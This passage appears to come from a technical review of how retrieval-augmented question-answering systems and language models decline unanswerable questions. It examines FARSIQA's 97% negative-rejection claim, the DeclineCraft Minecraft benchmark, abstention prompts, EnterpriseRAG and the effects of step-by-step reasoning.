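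Arora and colleagues use a stricter standard, under which one method beats another only if it has at least as many successes and no more errors, with a strict improvement in at least one of them. B does not beat A by this standard, because it makes fewer errors but also gives fewer correct answers. In their own results on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, their most cautious setting cut errors from 79.1% to 8.9% compared with training that rewarded only success, but successes fell by 3.1 percentage points. This trade-off is very favourable, since it is a net gain for any *c* above about 0.04, but no more than 20.9% of attempts could have succeeded before, so the model lost at least one success in seven. In the game Minesweeper, where a wrong move is irreversible, their training met the stricter standard by both raising successes and reducing errors.

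A composite score can make a trade-off look like an improvement. When Song and colleagues added refusal examples to their training data, Llama 2 7B's refusal score on ASQA rose from 39.15 to 66.12 and its correctness score rose from 51.79 to 52.48. Llama 3 8B's refusal score improved by a similar amount, but its correctness score fell from 56.54 to 53.94. The correctness score also goes up when a model stops answering unanswerable questions, so Llama 2 7B's small gain doesn't show that it kept all its correct answers.

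Thakur and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting three figures separately: the share of unanswerable questions on which the model correctly abstains, the share of answerable questions it attempts, and its accuracy on those attempts. When models could search again after rating their passages insufficient, average accuracy rose from 68.5% to 69.3%, but the correct abstention rate fell significantly in 30 of the 40 combinations of model and thinking setting. A single total could have hidden how small the accuracy gain was compared with the loss in correct abstention.

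B's extra refusals are better targeted than random ones would be. If A declined more questions at random until it also refused 30 of the 100 answerable ones, it would decline about 63 of the unanswerable ones and keep about 59 correct answers, whereas B declines 95 and keeps 65. To find out whether B is a better system or only a more cautious version of A, a researcher would need to raise A's threshold until it also refused 30% of the answerable questions. If A then declined about 95 of the unanswerable questions and still answered 65 of the others correctly, anyone with A could get B's results by changing a setting. For a system that reports no confidence, the researcher can use prompts that ask for different degrees of caution instead of changing a threshold.

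## Negative rejection and answer correctness on IslamicPCQA

FARSIQA answers Persian questions about Islam from a large collection of religious texts. It declined 97 of 100 questions meant to be unanswerable from that collection, while a simple RAG system declined 57. It also scored higher on answer correctness, 74.3% against 55.3%, so on these figures it did not sacrifice correct answers to decline more often. The strength of the 97% as evidence of safety depends mostly on which 100 questions its developers asked.

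### The dataset and the added questions

*IslamicPCQA* (Ghafouri, Aghajani Asl and colleagues, 2023) introduced a dataset of 12,282 Persian question-answer pairs from nine Islamic encyclopedias. It is modelled on HotpotQA, an English dataset of multi-hop questions, which require combining facts from more than one paragraph. The supporting facts and key sentences are marked for each question. The abstract mentions no unanswerable questions, and every entry pairs a question with an answer.

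For *FARSIQA*, Aghajani Asl and Minaei-Bidgoli (2025) wrote 100 negative rejection questions themselves. They combined these with 500 multi-hop questions from IslamicPCQA, another 100 multi-hop questions with irrelevant documents mixed into the retrieved ones, and 100 simple questions, such as how many units of prayer a traveller performs. Their abstract presents the 97% negative rejection score as part of an evaluation on IslamicPCQA, but none of the 100 questions used to calculate it came from that dataset.

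They describe the 100 questions as "out-of-domain or unanswerable" in one place and only as out-of-domain in others. The only example they print is a question about what the flag of Japan means. They don't report how many of the questions, if any, are about Islam.

A newer Persian dataset, *Parse* (2026), has 10,800 reasoning questions, including some unanswerable ones. But it covers general knowledge, so many of its questions would be as unrelated to FARSIQA's subject as a question about Japan's flag.

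### From the scope check to the answer

FARSIQA searches 735,000 documents from 11 encyclopedias and 12 question-and-answer sites, which the developers split into about 1.7 million passages. Most of the texts are Shi'a. The abstract's figure of "over one million documents" fits the number of passages better than the number of documents.

A language model first gives each question one of six labels. Two of the labels are for questions unrelated to Islam and for unethical questions, which the system rejects before it searches for anything. The other four mark the question as valid and determine which model will write the answer. The model answers the easiest valid questions, such as how many days Ramadan lasts, from memory without retrieval.

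The scope check is deliberately generous, with a prompt that allows any question connected to a specific Islamic person, book, concept, event or place. One example in the prompt asks what subject the author of a book about the Mushaf of Fatima took a doctorate in, which counts as valid because the book is Islamic.

The next step breaks the question into at most four shorter search queries. Aghajani Asl and Minaei-Bidgoli give the example of a question about where the author of the book *Al-Iqtisad ila Tariq al-Rashad* was born, for which the first queries search for the book's author. For each query, the system fetches three passages by keyword and three by similarity of meaning, merges the two rankings and keeps the best three. A model then discards irrelevant passages but is instructed to keep any doubtful ones.

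A model then checks whether the passages are sufficient by listing the facts that the question requires, recording which ones the passages confirm, and identifying any that are missing. In the example, the first search identifies the author as Sheikh Tusi but doesn't find his birthplace. Another model uses his name to write new queries, and the second search returns a passage saying that he was born in Tus. The system can run up to three of these rounds before a model writes the answer.

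### When evidence is still missing after the last round

Suppose the collection had no passage on Tusi's birthplace. After three rounds, the system would have a passage naming him as the author but nothing on where he was born. The main text of *FARSIQA* says the system writes its answer once it has sufficient evidence, but because it is limited to three rounds, it must sometimes proceed without enough evidence. The prompts in the appendix show what it does in that case.

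If the passages contain almost no direct or substantial information, the answering prompt requires the model to open with a fixed warning that it did not find complete information for a definitive answer, then give the best answer it can from what it has. The prompt allows the fixed refusal only if no passage contains anything relevant. The passage about Tusi's authorship is relevant, so the prompt calls for a warning and an attempted answer here.

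The model that writes the answer doesn't receive the result of the sufficiency check. Its prompt includes the passages and the question but not the list of missing facts, so it has to infer what is missing. When the check finds insufficient evidence, the system searches again, but this finding never leads directly to a refusal.

The prompt for the sufficiency check may also lead the model to overlook gaps. It tells the model to draw a conclusion when the passages contain strong clues, and to avoid "weak phrases" such as "it does not explicitly state". For example, it recommends inferring a person's nationality from their birthplace, which is often wrong. Multi-hop questions do require some inference, but these instructions make an unsupported step easier to accept.

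### How the judge recognises a refusal

Another language model, Llama 4 Maverick, judged all the replies. For the rejection questions, its input included the question and the reply but not the documents. The prompt described the question as out of domain, with no answer in the collection, and instructed the model to judge whether the system had correctly refused to give a "definitive answer".

FARSIQA's warning means much the same thing, that the evidence was incomplete for a definitive answer. A judge that followed this prompt could therefore accept a reply that gives the warning and then guesses, which the strict rule of Thakur and colleagues would reject. Aghajani Asl and Minaei-Bidgoli don't report how many of the 97 refusals were of this kind. Probably few were if most of the questions resembled the one about Japan's flag, since the scope check would have stopped those questions before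 the model wrote an answer.

A human expert agreed with the judge on 94 of 100 samples from the evaluation tasks. The paper does not report kappa or separate agreement for refusals, so this result is weak evidence of the judge's accuracy on borderline refusals.

### Comparing the versions of FARSIQA

Aghajani Asl and Minaei-Bidgoli also tested versions of FARSIQA that used a single model for every step, either a small model (Llama 3 8B class), a large one (Llama 3.1 70B class) or a reasoning model (DeepSeek-R1 class). The standard system uses a mixture of the three. Correctness here is an average score from 1 to 5, whereas the 74.3% above is the share of answers that scored at least 4.

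| Version | Negative rejection (%) | Correctness (1 to 5) | Fully faithful answers (%) | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model only | 74 | 3.38 | 35.4 | 30.1 |
| Large model only | 94 | 4.03 | 65.6 | 21.8 |
| Reasoning model only | 82 | 4.33 | 57.7 | 77.9 |
| Mixed system | 97 | 4.06 | 62.5 | 22.1 |

The reasoning model had the highest correctness but failed to decline 18 of the 100 questions, so choosing a model by correctness alone would have given a system that declined less reliably than the mixed one. The small model declined even fewer questions although its pipeline had the same scope check, which shows that the check's effectiveness depends on the model that applies it.

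With 100 questions, a score of 97% is compatible with a true rate of about 92% to 99%. The mixed system's 40-point lead over simple RAG is far too large to be chance, but its 3-point lead over the large model could easily be. All versions answered the same questions, so only the questions where two versions had different results show which is better. In the case most favourable to the mixed system, it differed from the large model on exactly three questions and succeeded on all three. If the two were equally good, a split that one-sided would still occur one time in four. The 15-point lead over the reasoning model is very unlikely to be chance. Even if the two versions had failed on entirely different questions, the split would be 18 to 3, which would happen by chance less than once in 500 times.

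Aghajani Asl and Minaei-Bidgoli attribute the mixed system's lead over the version with only the large model to its use of a large model for the scope check. But the version with only the large model also uses a large model for that step, so this cannot account for the difference, and chance is a simpler explanation.

### What the 97% measures

FARSIQA's scope check can reject the question about Japan's flag without a search. The simple RAG system has no such check, so its model has to decline after being given irrelevant religious texts. If the model learned the flag's meaning in training, it may answer instead. Most of the 40-point lead could therefore come from the added classification step, and Aghajani Asl and Minaei-Bidgoli say the lead highlights that step's role.

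They also credit repeated evidence gathering in their conclusion, but they report no test that supports this. They compared systems with one to four rounds of retrieval, and a judge preferred the answer after three rounds to the answer after one for 80.1% of questions. This is good evidence that the extra rounds improve answers, but they did not report rejection rates for those systems. They also did not test FARSIQA without the scope check, or a simple RAG system with it. Adding the check to a simple RAG system would be easy and would show how much of FARSIQA's lead is due to the rest of the pipeline.

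Questions about Islam that FARSIQA's collection can't answer matter more for safety. Users of a religious question-answering service are much more likely to ask about an obscure scholar than about a flag, and much less likely to spot an invented answer. The scope check is designed to let such questions through, so the sufficiency check has to detect that the answer is missing. The developers gave that task to Llama 3 8B, the smallest of their models.

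Compared with the judge's verdicts, the sufficiency check had an accuracy of 66.0%, a precision of 74.0% and a recall of 62.6%. Aghajani Asl and Minaei-Bidgoli interpret the precision and recall inconsistently. They take the precision to mean that the check is usually right when it finds the evidence sufficient, in which case low recall means that it often keeps searching when it already has enough. But they say the low recall means that it tends to stop too early, which would follow only if both figures described its detection of insufficient evidence.

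The three figures are enough to work out the results under both readings. The table gives them per 100 checks.

| | Figures describe detecting sufficient evidence | Figures describe detecting insufficient evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence sufficient, check stops the search | 36 | 30 |
| Evidence sufficient, check continues | 21 | 13 |
| Evidence insufficient, check continues | 30 | 36 |
| Evidence insufficient, check stops the search | 13 | 21 |
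| Share of insufficient evidence accepted as sufficient | 29% | 37% |

So the check accepted roughly three or four in ten sets of passages that lacked something essential. The true share could be higher, because the judge was told to call evidence sufficient if the main question could be answered, even with details missing. These errors don't give a rejection rate directly, since the answering model can still decline after the evidence passes the check. But they give no reason to expect a rate near 97% on questions about Islam.

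### Failures caused by gaps in the collection

The test unintentionally included some questions about Islam that the collection couldn't answer. Aghajani Asl and Minaei-Bidgoli examined 122 questions on which FARSIQA did badly and assigned each failure to one stage of the pipeline. A language model proposed each category, and human reviewers checked it.

| Stage | Share of failures (%) | Questions |
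|---|---|---|
| Writing the answer | 54.9 | 67 |
| Retrieval | 27.9 | 34 |
| Breaking up the question | 9.0 | 11 |
| Filtering passages | 5.7 | 7 |
| Sufficiency check | 2.5 | 3 |

The 34 retrieval failures occurred mainly because the collection lacked the required information. A test of negative rejection needs questions with such gaps, but *FARSIQA* doesn't report how the system replied to them. Some replies may have been refusals, since the correctness score compares each reply with the recorded answer and would mark even a justified refusal as wrong. Others were presumably unsupported answers. Counting the two separately would give a much more informative rejection rate, though one based on few questions, provided that the researchers included every question with such a gap.

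The sufficiency check accounts for only 2.5% of failures despite its 66.0% accuracy, partly because the reviewers assigned each failure to the earliest error in the pipeline. If the collection lacked a fact, the check wrongly passed the evidence, and the model then invented an answer, the failure would count under retrieval. The table therefore can't show how often FARSIQA answered when it should have declined.

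IslamicPCQA can be used to test this directly because its supporting facts are marked. A researcher could remove the paragraph that gives Tusi's birthplace, and any passage in the other encyclopedias that states it, then ask the question again.

### Correctness, faithfulness and false refusals

The gain in correctness is also less clear than it looks, because the paper gives two accounts of which questions the score covers. In the introduction, the 74.3% is for multi-hop questions, of which there were 500. In the results section, it is an average over all 800 questions. With 500 questions, each correct answer adds 0.2 percentage points, so neither 74.3% nor the simple system's 55.3% is possible. Both are possible with 800 questions, at 594 and 442 correct answers, and also with 700, which would leave out the rejection questions.

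*FARSIQA* reports in a figure caption that the system's correctness was markedly better on out-of-scope questions, so the judge scored correctness on those questions too. If all 800 questions count and a proper refusal scores as correct, FARSIQA's 40 additional refusals account for 5 of the 19 percentage points it gained in correctness. Without the rejection questions, it would have 497 correct answers out of 700 (71%) and the simple system 385 (55%). That is still a substantial improvement, but under these assumptions the headline results for negative rejection and answer correctness would partly count the same refusals.

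The faithfulness figures conflict more seriously. In the comparison with simple RAG, 81.6% of FARSIQA's answers are fully faithful, but in the comparison of models the figure is 62.5%. Both are supposed to describe the system with three rounds of retrieval, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. If the lower figure is the one comparable with simple RAG's 80.4%, FARSIQA would be considerably less faithful than the system it is meant to improve on. Neither figure is safe to use until the developers explain the discrepancy.

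They did not report a false refusal rate. Their failure categories don't include wrong decisions by the scope check either, so an Islamic question rejected at the first step would not clearly fit any of them. The system can't have declined everything, because it answered most questions correctly. If the correctness score covers all 800 questions, 203 of the 700 answerable ones scored below 4, so the false refusal rate is at most 29%. The true rate is probably much lower because the scope check is generous, but the published results are not enough to confirm this.

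### How two other studies measure abstention

Two other studies of Islamic question answering report how often models abstain, but all their questions have recorded answers. Their figures therefore can't be compared with FARSIQA's 97%.

*From RAG to Agentic RAG for Faithful Islamic Question Answering* (Bhatia, Mubarak and colleagues, 2026) introduces IslamicFaithQA, a set of 3,810 questions in Arabic and English, each with one short reference answer. GPT-4.1 labels every reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A hedged answer counts as correct if it includes the reference answer and adds nothing false, so expressing uncertainty alone doesn't count as abstention. On a sample of 200 replies, its labels matched human labels 79% of the time.

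The table shows the Arabic results, in percent, for five models without retrieval. The last column is correct answers minus incorrect answers, which is the score at *c* = 1.

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted | Correct minus incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fanar-2-27B | 48.2 | 21.5 | 30.3 | 26.7 |
| ALLaM-7B | 42.7 | 52.9 | 4.4 | −10.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 16.0 | 12.5 | 71.5 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.0 | 74.0 | 13.0 | −61.0 |
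| Qwen3-8B | 8.8 | 10.0 | 81.2 | −1.2 |

ALLaM-7B gave more than twice as many correct answers as Qwen3-14B but scored worse when wrong answers carried a penalty. The Qwen3 models' high abstention rates may overstate how often they admitted to not knowing the answer, because "not attempted" also includes vague replies that neither contain nor contradict the reference answer.

Retrieval makes the label harder to interpret. Bhatia and colleagues gave the models access to the 6,236 verses of the Qur'an, but more than a quarter of their questions concern inheritance law and another 17% concern jurisprudence, which also depend on other sources. They acknowledge that this may put such questions at a disadvantage. If the verses don't contain the answer, a system limited to its documents should decline, but it would get no credit for doing so on this test.

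They also compared ordinary retrieval with a version in which the model searches repeatedly and reads individual verses. Of 36 questions that only the second version answered correctly, the first left 24 unattempted and answered 12 wrongly. Further searching can therefore turn an abstention into a correct answer, but they don't report how many abstentions became wrong answers.

Atif and colleagues studied rulings using 120 questions in two languages, with an answer for each of the four Sunni schools, which makes 960 pairs. They tested abstention on a tenth of these, 48 in each language, and counted a reply of "I don't know" as an abstention. They warned all models against mistakes, and also tried a stricter version that repeated the instruction and added that a wrong answer would send the user to prison.

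The strict warning left Gemini 2.0 Flash's abstention rate on the Arabic questions at 90%. Fanar abstained on 84% of them and GPT-4o on 38%, but GPT-4o still got 30% wrong. In English, the stricter warning had the opposite effect on Fanar, whose abstention rate fell from about 25% to 4% (roughly 12 questions to 2) while its error rate rose from 48% to 54%.

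## What makes systems decline more or less often

The comparison between FARSIQA and simple RAG changed the scope check, the search and the evidence check at once, so it can't show which of them raised the rejection rate. To find a cause, researchers have to change one part and keep the questions the same. Thakur and colleagues did this on a large scale in October 2026 with DeclineCraft, their Minecraft benchmark. They found that models decline unanswerable questions far more often when given documents, but that further searching, more passages and better ranking tend to reverse part of this increase.

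### The DeclineCraft benchmark

The searchable collection is the Minecraft wiki as it stood on 31 March 2025, with 2,642 pages. The benchmark has 700 answerable questions about facts in that collection and 300 unanswerable ones about facts from 170 pages added to the wiki later. Every question opens with a short scenario. For example, the question about copper horse armor begins with a player riding across the plains and charging a jump over a fence gate. The scenarios are drawn from the older pages, so they steer the search toward pages in the collection that lack the answer.

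Thakur and colleagues tested 27 models from 14 families. Thirteen can either answer directly or reason at length first, and were run both ways, for a total of 40 configurations. Each configuration was tested on all 1,000 questions three times: without documents, with five passages from one search, and with the option of requesting up to two more rounds of search. The three measures are the correct abstention rate (in which guesses and premise denials don't count), the attempt rate on answerable questions, and accuracy. Accuracy is the average score on all 700 answerable questions, with 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for a partly correct one, and 0 for a wrong answer or an abstention.

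Some of the "unanswerable" questions can be answered correctly by guessing. Without documents, GPT-OSS 120B scored 19.8% on them. Its training data end in June 2024, too early to include the new pages, so it was presumably guessing from the game's older rules. No other model scored higher, which suggests that none had learned the new facts.

### Retrieval compared with no retrieval

The table gives percentages for the average configuration and for eight individual ones, including the best and the worst at abstaining with one search.

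| Configuration | Abstention, no documents | Abstention, one search | Abstention, up to three searches | Attempt rate, one search | Accuracy, one search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 40 | 17.1 | 56.4 | 46.4 | 97.3 | 68.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no reasoning | 45.0 | 87.7 | 84.0 | 78.7 | 56.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B, no reasoning | 6.0 | 83.3 | 76.0 | 95.7 | 69.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.7 | 71.3 | 66.7 | 95.1 | 76.2 |
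| GPT-5 mini | 43.0 | 70.3 | 52.7 | 97.6 | 73.9 |
| OLMo 3 32B Think | 9.3 | 56.3 | 24.7 | 95.7 | 62.8 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.0 | 33.0 | 24.7 | 99.6 | 72.9 |
| Qwen3.5 27B, with reasoning | 0.5 | 15.6 | 12.8 | 99.9 | 76.3 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 8.7 | 13.0 | 6.0 | 99.4 | 72.0 |

One search raised the abstention rate significantly in 38 of the 40 configurations. The rate fell only for Qwen3 30B-A3B without reasoning, from 49.0% to 44.7%, and that drop could be due to chance. The average attempt rate on answerable questions also rose, from 90.6% to 97.3%.

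Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest abstention rate, but it also did not attempt more than a fifth of the answerable questions. Gemma 4 31B's abstention rate was within five points of Gemini's, and it attempted nearly all of the answerable questions. At the low end, Qwen3.5 27B with reasoning was among the most accurate configurations but declined to answer fewer than one in six unanswerable questions.

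A plausible reason documents help so much is that a model can compare the question with a few passages instead of having to judge whether it remembers a fact. Gemma 4 31B did this when it replied that its text listed only leather, iron, gold and diamond armor. The experiment doesn't isolate this explanation, though, because the prompt also changed. With documents, models were told to refuse if "the provided context or your own knowledge does not contain the answer", which a model could interpret as an instruction to refuse whenever the passages lacked the answer. Without documents, the prompt mentioned only the model's own knowledge.

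The wording of the prompt probably also explains why two studies disagree about models that have no documents. Without documents, Qwen3 4B declined only 27.3% of the unanswerable questions in DeclineCraft, even without reasoning. Kochergin and Konovalov reported a rate of 99% for Qwen3-4B. In DeclineCraft the model had to judge whether it knew the answer, but in Kochergin and Konovalov's test it only had to judge whether its documents contained the answer, and it had none.

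### More searches and more passages

In the version with repeated search, the model receives the first five passages and labels them sufficient or insufficient. If they are insufficient, it writes up to five follow-up questions. Each round of questions adds at most five passages, so the model may have 15 after two extra rounds. It then gets the usual prompt and writes its reply.

The extra searching lowered the abstention rate in all 40 configurations, and the drop was statistically significant in 30 of them. The average drop was 10 percentage points. OLMo 3 32B Think dropped the most, by 31.6 points, while Qwen3 8B without reasoning dropped by only 1.7. Average accuracy rose from 68.5% to 69.3%. Judging by these figures, the gain in accuracy doesn't justify the extra searching for any collection with many gaps.

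In one example, GPT-OSS 120B went from abstaining to giving a wrong answer after further searching. It was asked for the distinct archetypes of the Sulfur Cube, a creature added to the game after the cut-off. The creature has twelve. Without documents, the model invented three. With five passages, it responded that the context did not contain the answer. Further searching retrieved a page on the Magma Cube, an older creature. The model then claimed that the Magma Cube was sometimes called a Sulfur Cube and listed its three sizes.

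Thakur and colleagues suggest that relevant-looking passages encourage this kind of substitution, but they acknowledge that their comparison doesn't identify the cause. Repeated search changes the queries, adds passages and makes the model assess its own evidence. The assessment prompt could matter too, because it tells the model to judge only whether the passages are sufficient, not whether it should answer at all. FARSIQA also searches up to three times, but rejection rates for each number of rounds are missing and would be useful.

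A separate test varied the number of passages. Eleven models had an average abstention rate of 56.8% with five passages from one search, 51.7% with ten, and 44.9% with repeated search. More text can therefore explain part of the fall, and may explain most of it, since repeated search can supply more than ten passages.

A separate run with eight models, none of them using a reasoning mode, covered a wider range.

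| Passages from one search | Average abstention rate (%) | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.5 | 54.7 |
| 2 | 56.0 | 64.5 |
| 3 | 54.8 | 68.2 |
| 5 | 52.4 | 70.4 |
| 10 | 49.9 | 72.2 |

On average, going from one passage to five raises accuracy by nearly 16 points and lowers abstention by 6, a trade most operators would accept. Going from five to ten is harder to justify, because accuracy rises by only 1.8 points while abstention falls by 2.5. The effect varies by model. Llama 3.3 70B's abstention rate fell from 75.3% to 69.0% between five and ten passages with no gain in accuracy, whereas Qwen3 32B abstained slightly more often with ten.

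### Better search

Better search had a similar effect. Thakur and colleagues gave 12 models five passages from each of six search methods. In query rewriting, a language model turns the player's question into three shorter search queries. In reranking, a second model reorders the results.

| Search method | Average abstention rate (%) | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 59.4 | 65.7 |
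| Similarity of meaning | 52.2 | 70.6 |
| Both combined (the default) | 54.7 | 70.1 |
| Default with reranking | 52.5 | 71.5 |
| Default with query rewriting | 52.5 | 69.4 |
| Default with rewriting and reranking | 49.8 | 71.4 |

Keyword search gave the lowest accuracy and the highest abstention rate. Adding both rewriting and reranking to the default setup lowered abstention in all 12 models, by 4.9 points on average.

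This may be because the irrelevant passages that better search ranks high are more misleading, as Amiraz and colleagues found. No passage in the collection answers DeclineCraft's unanswerable questions, so better search can only find passages that are more closely related to the question but still don't answer it. This explanation is a conjecture, because nobody measured how misleading these passages were.

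The effect is also less certain than a fall in all 12 models suggests. Of 60 comparisons between an alternative method and the default, only three were statistically significant. Twelve falls out of twelve would be very unlikely by chance if the models were independent, but they all answered the same questions from the same passages, so if those passages were unusually misleading, every model would have done worse.

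The player's scenario also adds near-misses. For 71.3% of the unanswerable questions, the five passages included at least one that the scenario was based on. When Thakur and colleagues removed the scenarios, the abstention rate rose in all ten models, from 50.9% to 57.4% on average. They removed the scenario from both the search query and the model's prompt at once, so either change could be responsible. Either way, a test that uses short questions without background will probably overstate how often a system declines when people describe their situation before asking.

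### Instructions to abstain

An explicit instruction can nearly eliminate unsupported answers when the evidence is missing, but it works much less well when the evidence is wrong. Setiawan showed this in August 2026 with three small models (Phi-4-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B) and five ways of deciding whether to answer:

- **Basic prompt:** answer only from the passages, with no mention of abstaining.
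- **Instruction:** the same, plus an order to abstain if the passages don't contain enough information.
- **Reasoning:** first work through whether the passages are sufficient, then decide.
- **Answer comparison:** answer the question a second time without documents, and abstain if that answer is confident and differs from the one based on the passages.
- **Contradiction check:** get the same second answer, but abstain if a separate model finds that a passage contradicts it.

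The table shows the percentage of questions answered in each case, averaged over the three models and two datasets. The two middle columns cover the 532 questions for which Setiawan could alter a passage to name a wrong answer. The models should have abstained on all of them. The last column shows how often the models abstained, despite good passages, on questions they had answered correctly under the plain instruction.

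| Method | Answered, good passages | Answered, no passage with the answer | Answered, one altered passage | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 91.7 | 6.2 | 58.2 | 0.2 |
| Instruction | 79.3 | 0.3 | 41.6 | 0.0 |
| Reasoning | 78.5 | 0.0 | 37.8 | 5.3 |
| Answer comparison | 33.4 | 0.1 | 13.3 | 49.8 |
| Contradiction check | 54.7 | 0.2 | 14.0 | 31.0 |

(The zero for the instruction in the last column is there by definition, since its own correct answers are the baseline.)

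When the answer was missing, the models rarely answered even under the basic prompt, and most of the exceptions came from Phi-4-mini on one dataset. The output format may be part of the reason, because every reply had to fill in a field with either "answer" or "abstain", so the models had the option of declining even under the basic prompt.

The instruction also made models withhold some correct answers, which the last column can't show. In 378 cases with good passages, a model that had answered under the basic prompt abstained under the instruction. A little over half of the withheld answers had been wrong, but 45.8% had been correct.

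With an altered passage, the rate under the instruction to abstain averaged 41.6% but ranged from 13.6% for Phi-4-mini on one dataset to 74.3% for Llama 3.1 8B on the other. Setiawan argues that such an instruction makes a model check whether it has enough information, and that a fluent passage with the wrong name passes that check. Asking the model to reason first about whether it had enough information reduced the rate by less than four points, as one would expect if this explanation is correct.

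The last two methods look for conflict instead, and they cut the rate to about 14%. Much of that drop comes from declining more questions of every kind. The contradiction check is better at telling good passages from altered ones, though. It answered over half of the questions that came with good passages, and did about as well as the answer comparison on the altered ones. Both methods depend on what the model remembers, so neither can find a conflict if the model remembers the same wrong answer that the passage gives.

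Models also decline more often on DeclineCraft when they are told to use only the documents supplied. Thakur and colleagues borrowed the answering prompt from *RefusalBench* and supplied one passage per question. The six models they tested declined 93 to 99% of the unanswerable questions. They also declined 33 to 78% of the answerable ones, compared with 5 to 19% under a prompt that allowed them to use their own knowledge. Some of those refusals were correct under the instruction, because the supplied passage was the one the question was based on only 46% of the time.

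The evidence from business use is less encouraging. EnterpriseRAG, which Miao and colleagues published in August 2026, includes 227 cases in which the documents are on the right topic but don't contain enough information to answer the question. Each case also has an average of about eight requirements, such as for format, tone and sources. The best of 13 models, Claude Opus 4.5, declined to answer in 42.7% of these cases, and the worst, Qwen3-30B-Instruct, declined in 6.6%.

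Some cases included explicit rules on how to handle evidence. The rejection rate differed significantly between cases with and without rules in only two of the 13 models, but all 13 pointed out contradictions between documents more often when the case included rules. Miao and colleagues suggest this is because a contradiction is visible in the text, whereas noticing a gap requires judging whether the evidence is sufficient, which is harder. They did not assign the rules at random, so the cases with rules may have differed in other ways. The rules also covered citation and choice of sources, and it is unclear how many told the model what to do when evidence was missing.

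This seems to reverse Setiawan's result, since his instruction worked for missing evidence and failed for false evidence. But the two tests used different kinds of false evidence. In Setiawan's, nothing in the other four passages contradicted the altered one, while in EnterpriseRAG the model was given both conflicting statements. The results on missing evidence are harder to reconcile. One likely reason for the difference is that Setiawan's models had a single decision to make and a field to record it in, while those in EnterpriseRAG had to meet many other demands in the same reply.

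### Model size and age

Larger models in DeclineCraft were more accurate but no better at abstaining. Among the 20 models with published weights, the rank correlation between total size and accuracy was 0.60, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical order. The correlation between size and abstention was −0.24, which is not statistically significant. Release date was not significantly correlated with abstention either, at −0.16 across all 27 models.

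Size and age may still affect how often a model abstains. With 20 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.45 to be statistically significant, so a moderate effect could go undetected. The relationship between size and abstention also varies by model family. With one search, the abstention rates of the Gemma 3 models rise with size, from 56.7% at 4 billion parameters to 71.3% at 27 billion. GPT-5 mini abstains more often than the smaller GPT-5 nano, but GPT-4.1 mini abstains much less often than GPT-4.1 nano (33.0% versus 60.0%).

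Whether newer models decline more often depends on whether premise denials count as declining. Under the lenient count, which includes them, newer models do better, with a significant correlation of 0.47 with release date. Newer families such as Qwen3.5 more often claim that the unfamiliar item doesn't exist. Under the strict count, which excludes these denials, there is no sign of improvement.

Neither DeclineCraft nor EnterpriseRAG covers the leading proprietary models of autumn 2026. Their newest proprietary models are Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5, both from 2025. The 2026 models in DeclineCraft have open weights, and their abstention rates differ so much that a release date is little help in predicting how a newer model would do. With one search and no reasoning, Gemma 4 31B abstained on 83.3% of the unanswerable questions and Qwen3.5 27B on 36.0%.

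### Step-by-step reasoning

Many recent models can write out a long chain of reasoning before they reply. Thakur and colleagues compared 13 models with this mode off and on, using the same weights and questions. Without documents, reasoning significantly lowered the abstention rate in eight models and significantly raised it in none. With documents, the average rate hardly changed, but the rates of individual models rose or fell substantially, as these percentages show.

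| Model | No documents, reasoning off | No documents, reasoning on | One search, reasoning off | One search, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.0 | 6.7 | 87.7 | 73.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.0 | 6.7 | 83.3 | 65.0 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 17.0 | 2.8 | 57.7 | 52.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 23.0 | 22.2 | 35.0 | 63.4 |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 49.0 | 11.4 | 44.7 | 60.5 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 2.3 | 0.5 | 36.0 | 15.6 |

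With one search, the six Qwen3 models gained 11.6 points on average from reasoning, and the other seven models lost the same amount. In the Qwen3 models, reasoning turned 283 attempted answers into abstentions and only 61 abstentions into answers. The data don't show why the Qwen3 models differ from the others.

Without documents, reasoning turned 681 abstentions into 309 answers and 372 denials that the item existed. A model may be concluding that an item doesn't exist because it has no record of it. The labels can't confirm this because they come from the final replies and not from the reasoning, but the labels do explain why the average fall disappears under the lenient count.

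Studies have also found that models abstain less often after reasoning training. Kirichenko and colleagues reported this in *AbstentionBench* in 2025. Their test draws on 20 datasets, with questions that lack necessary information, rest on a false premise or have no known answer, and it supplies no retrieved documents. A difference in definitions can't easily explain the drop. Their rubric counts a reply that challenges the question as an abstention, so a mere shift from admitting ignorance to denying the premise should not have lowered the rate much.

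*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models from six families with their ordinary instruction-tuned versions. The models were tested on questions from *AbstentionBench* and on school mathematics problems with a necessary number removed. The reasoning models were better at answering than at abstaining, even though the prompt warned them that information might be missing. The ordinary versions were better at abstaining than at answering, mainly because of four of the six pairs.

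The reasoning models that Tsvilodub and colleagues tested also tended to write more on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones, yet they usually mentioned the missing information within about the first quarter of the text. The researchers suggest that the rest, which may include repeated attempts at a solution, could make the final decision worse. They attribute the gap between the two kinds of model to reasoning training, which is reasonable, though two released versions of a model can also differ in other parts of their training.

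Reasoning seems to reduce abstention when a model has only the question and its memory, while with documents the effect depends on the model. EnterpriseRAG gave its models documents, and Qwen3-235B-Thinking declined 27.8% of the cases where these were insufficient, 18.1 points more than the ordinary version of the same model. DeclineCraft also shows a gain from reasoning for the Qwen3 family when documents are present. The studies therefore conflict less than their summaries suggest.

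### Comparing rates between studies

A model's abstention rate on one test poorly predicts its rate on another. In DeclineCraft, Qwen3 235B abstained on 51.7% of unanswerable questions with one search and no reasoning, and on 58.0% with reasoning. The corresponding figures for the Qwen3-235B models in EnterpriseRAG are about 9.7% and 27.8%, though those models are a later release, so the match is not exact. Setiawan's much smaller models, when told to abstain, did so on more than 99% of questions whose answer was missing.

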